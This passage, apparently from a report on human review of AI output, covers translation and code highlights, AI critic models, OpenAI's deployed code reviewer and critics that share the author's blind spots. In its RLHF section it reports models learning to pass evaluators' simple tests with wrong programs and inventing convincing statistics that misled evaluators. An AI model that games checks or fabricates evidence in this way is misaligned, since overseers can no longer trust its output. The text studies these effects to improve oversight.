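| Dutch: major errors left | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Highlights raised the share of planted errors that translators caught from 44% to at least 60%. But even when the software highlighted every planted error, translators missed 40% of them. In one medical abstract, the researchers had removed a negative, so the translation reported significant differences where the original reported none. Three of the six translators without highlights caught this error, but only two of the six with uncertainty highlights did, even though the software had marked it for all six.

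The results for other errors were much less consistent. Italian translators with uncertainty highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, yet they left more than twice as many major errors. Dutch translators with the same highlights changed less text than those without and left fewer major errors. Each figure is an average of only three people, so one careful or careless translator could account for much of the difference.

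Highlights also affected how people treated the rest of the text. On the social media posts, Dutch translators with highlights changed 7% to 11% of the unmarked text, while those without highlights changed 15% to 17% of the same text. The Dutch translators with highlights may have paid less attention to unmarked words. Italian translators, however, changed more of the unmarked text with highlights (13% to 18%) than without them (4% to 7%).

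Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may partly explain why the two languages differ. With three people in each group, personal habits seem just as likely. The Italian translators who worked without highlights may tend to edit lightly.

Unmarked text contains correct words as well as errors, so changing less of it isn't necessarily a mistake. The planted errors are a more direct test. The error detector left three of them unmarked in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights detected 36% of these three, and those without highlights detected 39%, so there is little sign of overall harm. But the results differed greatly between errors. One error consisted of words that the researchers had added to a translation. All six translators without highlights caught it, but only three of the six with highlights did. Translators with highlights detected the other two errors, both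 wrong acronyms, more often than those without.

No source of highlights made the translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators worked more slowly on medical texts with highlights than in a later task without them, and some took twice as long. The same proportion worked faster with highlights on social media posts. The researchers suspect that highlights in medical texts prompted slow terminology checks, while style problems in the posts were quick to fix.

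Translators may have underestimated how useful the highlights were. Most said the highlights neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest the highlights did help. Some translators noticed that the software had missed errors and reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". This was sensible, but they lost the benefit of knowing where to look first.

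### Improbable code and code that needs changing

A highlight can help people catch errors only if it marks a likely error. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. An obvious way to find doubtful code is to highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

But improbable code isn't necessarily wrong. A programmer could choose many sensible names for a variable, so any one of them may be improbable. A common mistake, however, may be very probable. In the supplier email, such a tool might mark the greeting, which could take many forms, but not 12 May.

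Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with marking the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To find those tokens, they had nine programmers correct code by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and marked whatever at least four of the six people who worked on each program had changed. Then 30 other programmers corrected three of the programs, one with each kind of highlight and one with none, in up to ten minutes per program.

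| Average | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster when the software marked likely edits than when it marked improbable tokens. With likely edits marked, they also added significantly less code than without highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that editing was more efficient but not that the work was more accurate. The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because 70% of people ran out of time without highlights, compared with 44% when likely edits were marked.

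Programmers still kept 35% of the likely-edit tokens when the software highlighted them, compared with 54% of the same tokens when it didn't. Highlighting improbable tokens made almost no difference to how many they kept (74% compared with 77%). They seem to have ignored highlights that didn't suggest a plausible change.

This makes the translators' results with uncertainty highlights surprisingly good, since the highlights marked all 13 planted errors. One explanation is that the method measured how much the probabilities varied, which may be a better sign of an error than a low probability. Another is that the translation model hadn't written the planted errors, and its probabilities may vary much less on its own mistakes. If so, testing with planted errors makes the method look better than it is.

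The likely-edit highlights were also based on corrections people had already made to the same code, which a tool in ordinary use wouldn't have. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a tool trained on programmers' edits can only learn to mark mistakes that programmers notice. If most programmers overlook an insecure way of storing passwords, the tool will leave it unmarked, and the next programmer may therefore assume it is safe. One participant said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

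Missing code creates a similar problem. One program converted numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted zero. Deleting the marked zero was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the program still failed in a special case it had no code for. This incomplete repair was submitted by 3 of 9 people with likely edits marked, 3 of 10 with improbable tokens marked, and 2 of 11 without highlights, so the highlights didn't clearly make people more likely to miss the omission. Among the people who missed it, those with likely edits marked spent less time on the program, perhaps because deleting the zero seemed sufficient.

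### Teaching a model to criticise

Unlike a highlight, a written critique can describe an omission. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a story about a king who does all the work himself. An AI summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting.

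Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques by imitating human-written examples. People wrote summaries that answered questions about a passage, and the model learned to write similar ones. People then criticised the model's summaries, and the model learned to write similar criticisms. Finally, people judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements so that it could rank its critiques.

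To test whether AI critiques helped reviewers, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw. Other people reviewed the summaries, either with up to eight critiques or with none. Reviewers who saw critiques could adopt one with a click and then edit it.

Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without them. They also made more valid criticisms per summary, 0.96 with critiques compared with 0.62 without. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with critiques and 73% without.

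Reviewers with AI help made more criticisms, and a similar share were invalid, so they also raised more false alarms. Those figures imply about 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with AI help and 0.23 without. The extra false alarms seem acceptable given how many more real flaws reviewers found, but they also suggest that some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to criticise. Reviewers edited only 15% of the AI critiques they adopted, so they exercised control mostly by deciding which ones to keep.

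### People, critics and both together

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a later OpenAI experiment by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), studied code instead of summaries. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on bugs whose locations they already knew. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing AI critic sometimes missed each bug.

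The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They judged whether each one mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or included trivial or invented ones. A second model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly. The contractors could agree more easily on which critiques were good because they knew where one bug was.

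CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

The researchers also compared people alone, CriticGPT alone and people using CriticGPT on natural bugs that someone had already found in ChatGPT's code. People using CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but about as complete as CriticGPT's own. People working alone made the fewest invented or trivial complaints, CriticGPT alone made the most, and people using CriticGPT fell in between. Adding a person to CriticGPT therefore mainly reduced false alarms, with no clear gain in bugs caught.

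The way the contractors worked helps explain this. CriticGPT drafted a review that they could edit freely. They commonly kept its comments unchanged or removed them, and less often added their own, so in effect they used free editing mainly to accept or reject the critic's comments.

Suppose a reviewer alone would catch 40% of the faults and a critic would catch 60%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, so together they could catch 76%. But the total stays at 60% if the reviewer only notices faults that the critic also finds, or if the reviewer reads the critique and stops looking for others. The combined result in the experiment is closer to these last two cases, though it can't show which of them applies.

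On a task from Perry's study of insecure code, ChatGPT used the same inadequate folder check as the AI assistant in that study. CriticGPT's comment explained that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, and it gave a safer method. A reviewer without security knowledge would need both. But other CriticGPT comments exaggerated problems in the same code, and at least one of its criticisms of another program from Perry's study was false.

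False complaints take time to check, even when reviewers reject them. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. They could adjust how many claims the critic made, but didn't know which balance between the two would help reviewers most.

The critic also examined ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of flawless-rated answers. The critic seems to have found many faults that the first reviewer missed, but the two percentages come from different groups of answers, and the critiques may have influenced the people who read them.

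Critiques didn't significantly help people with a harder task. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. An early version of the critic mostly failed to spot the bugs. The researchers had generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but only one critique of each solution, so a critic given more computing power might have done better.

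The models in these experiments are now old, and current critic models would catch many of the bugs they missed. But current models also write longer and harder programs, so a large share of bugs could still remain after a critique.

### When training rewards approval

Training can change how hard a fault is to notice, though the experiments so far treat this difficulty as fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they look right, the training can reward answers for looking right.

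Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

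For the questions, the researchers based approval on general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots and on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, they imitated approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. A trial had shown that people usually judged programs with two or three simple tests.

| | All judgements wrong: before training | After | Wrong answers approved: before training | After |
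|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. For questions with the task-specific training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two possible answers.

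Wen and colleagues call approving a wrong answer a false positive. The hit rate for programs, meaning the share of wrong programs that evaluators rejected, fell from about 70% to 52%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the drop wasn't due to laziness.

Training made the models better at passing the checks people used. Their wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote, had a more tangled structure and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58% of the full set, but its error was much easier to find.

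On the reading questions, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. A reviewer could spend some time improving the wording of such an argument without going back to the passage.

When the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct answers, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This makes it more likely that the flawed approval signal caused the problem. However, the experiment used small models and tight time limits, and the evidence for programs comes from only ten people. With more time, the evaluators might have caught many of the errors, but in ordinary work people often give an AI draft less than ten minutes.

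The result affects any interface that relies on a person to notice a fault. If reviewers recognise only 52 of 100 wrong programs, even a perfect editing tool can't help them repair the other 48, because they have no reason to use it on those programs. Evaluators in this experiment could only judge the answers, so we don't know whether they would have been harder to fool if they could have commented on particular passages or edited freely.

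Approvals collected through an interface can also be used to train the model. Suppose managers accept more emails when the date comes with a weekday, because this looks careful. A model trained on their clicks might learn to add a matching weekday to a wrong date, removing a clue that could have helped the manager catch the error. A saboteur could do this on purpose, but training could also cause it without any intent to deceive.

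### AI review in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports on an AI critic that OpenAI put into everyday use. It reviews proposed changes to software and comments on them before programmers adopt them. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 changes a day outside the company.

The designers deliberately had it report fewer suspected faults than it could, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They weigh each possible comment by its expected value:

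value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the cost saved by catching the fault, V is the cost of checking the comment, and F is the additional cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth showing when:

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

For example, if catching a fault saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, the tool should comment only if the probability of a fault is above about 21%. If catching the fault saves 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%.

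This is a sensible way to protect reviewers' attention, but an absence of comments doesn't show that the code is sound, because the tool may have detected a possible fault that fell below the threshold. For possible sabotage, S could be so large that even a very unlikely fault would be worth reporting. That setting would raise many false alarms, and people might start dismissing every alarm.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Programmers altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes to code that programmers had adopted.

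These figures show that programmers found many of the comments worth acting on. They don't show what share of faults the reviewer caught, because nobody knows how many it missed. A changed line also doesn't prove that the comment was right, since a programmer may make a harmless change just to satisfy the tool. The paper acknowledges that teams could come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code has no faults, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

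Recent aids that break work into parts have had mixed results. Interactive displays helped students locate errors in maths solutions, but Grunde-McLaughlin's list of assumptions made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Like critiques, these aids can direct attention to the wrong place.

### Critics that share the author's blind spots

An AI critic is least useful when it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. If the model writes a reply that wrongly describes a medicine as safe during pregnancy, a critic built from the same model may not flag the error. A physician reading both the reply and the review could then be falsely reassured.

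A model can sometimes find mistakes in its own work, because finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Larger models were better at finding faults in their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the models also seemed able to detect some poor answers without producing a critique that explained what was wrong, so a reviewer who receives only the critique doesn't benefit from that ability.

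OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer also share an underlying model. Programmers act on the reviewer's comments at similar rates whether the code was written by AI or by a person, so Trębacz and colleagues conclude that sharing a model hasn't meaningfully weakened the review so far. This is weak evidence about shared blind spots, because faults that both systems miss get no comments and so don't affect these rates.

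Another of their tests gives more reason for concern. They measured how many known faults the reviewer found as they reduced its computing budget. It found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. The AI's mistakes may have been harder to find. Since the test included only faults people had already identified, it couldn't measure faults that both people and the reviewer miss.

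Using a different model as the critic may help, but two models trained on similar text and human approval can still make the same mistakes. Detection methods that work on deliberately planted faults may also miss faults that arise unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than chance at detecting wrong programs from a model given ordinary training on human approval.

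A more promising approach is to give the critic evidence that the draft doesn't contain. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the proposed changes. Similarly, a critic that can read the manager's calendar as well as the supplier email could catch the wrong date.
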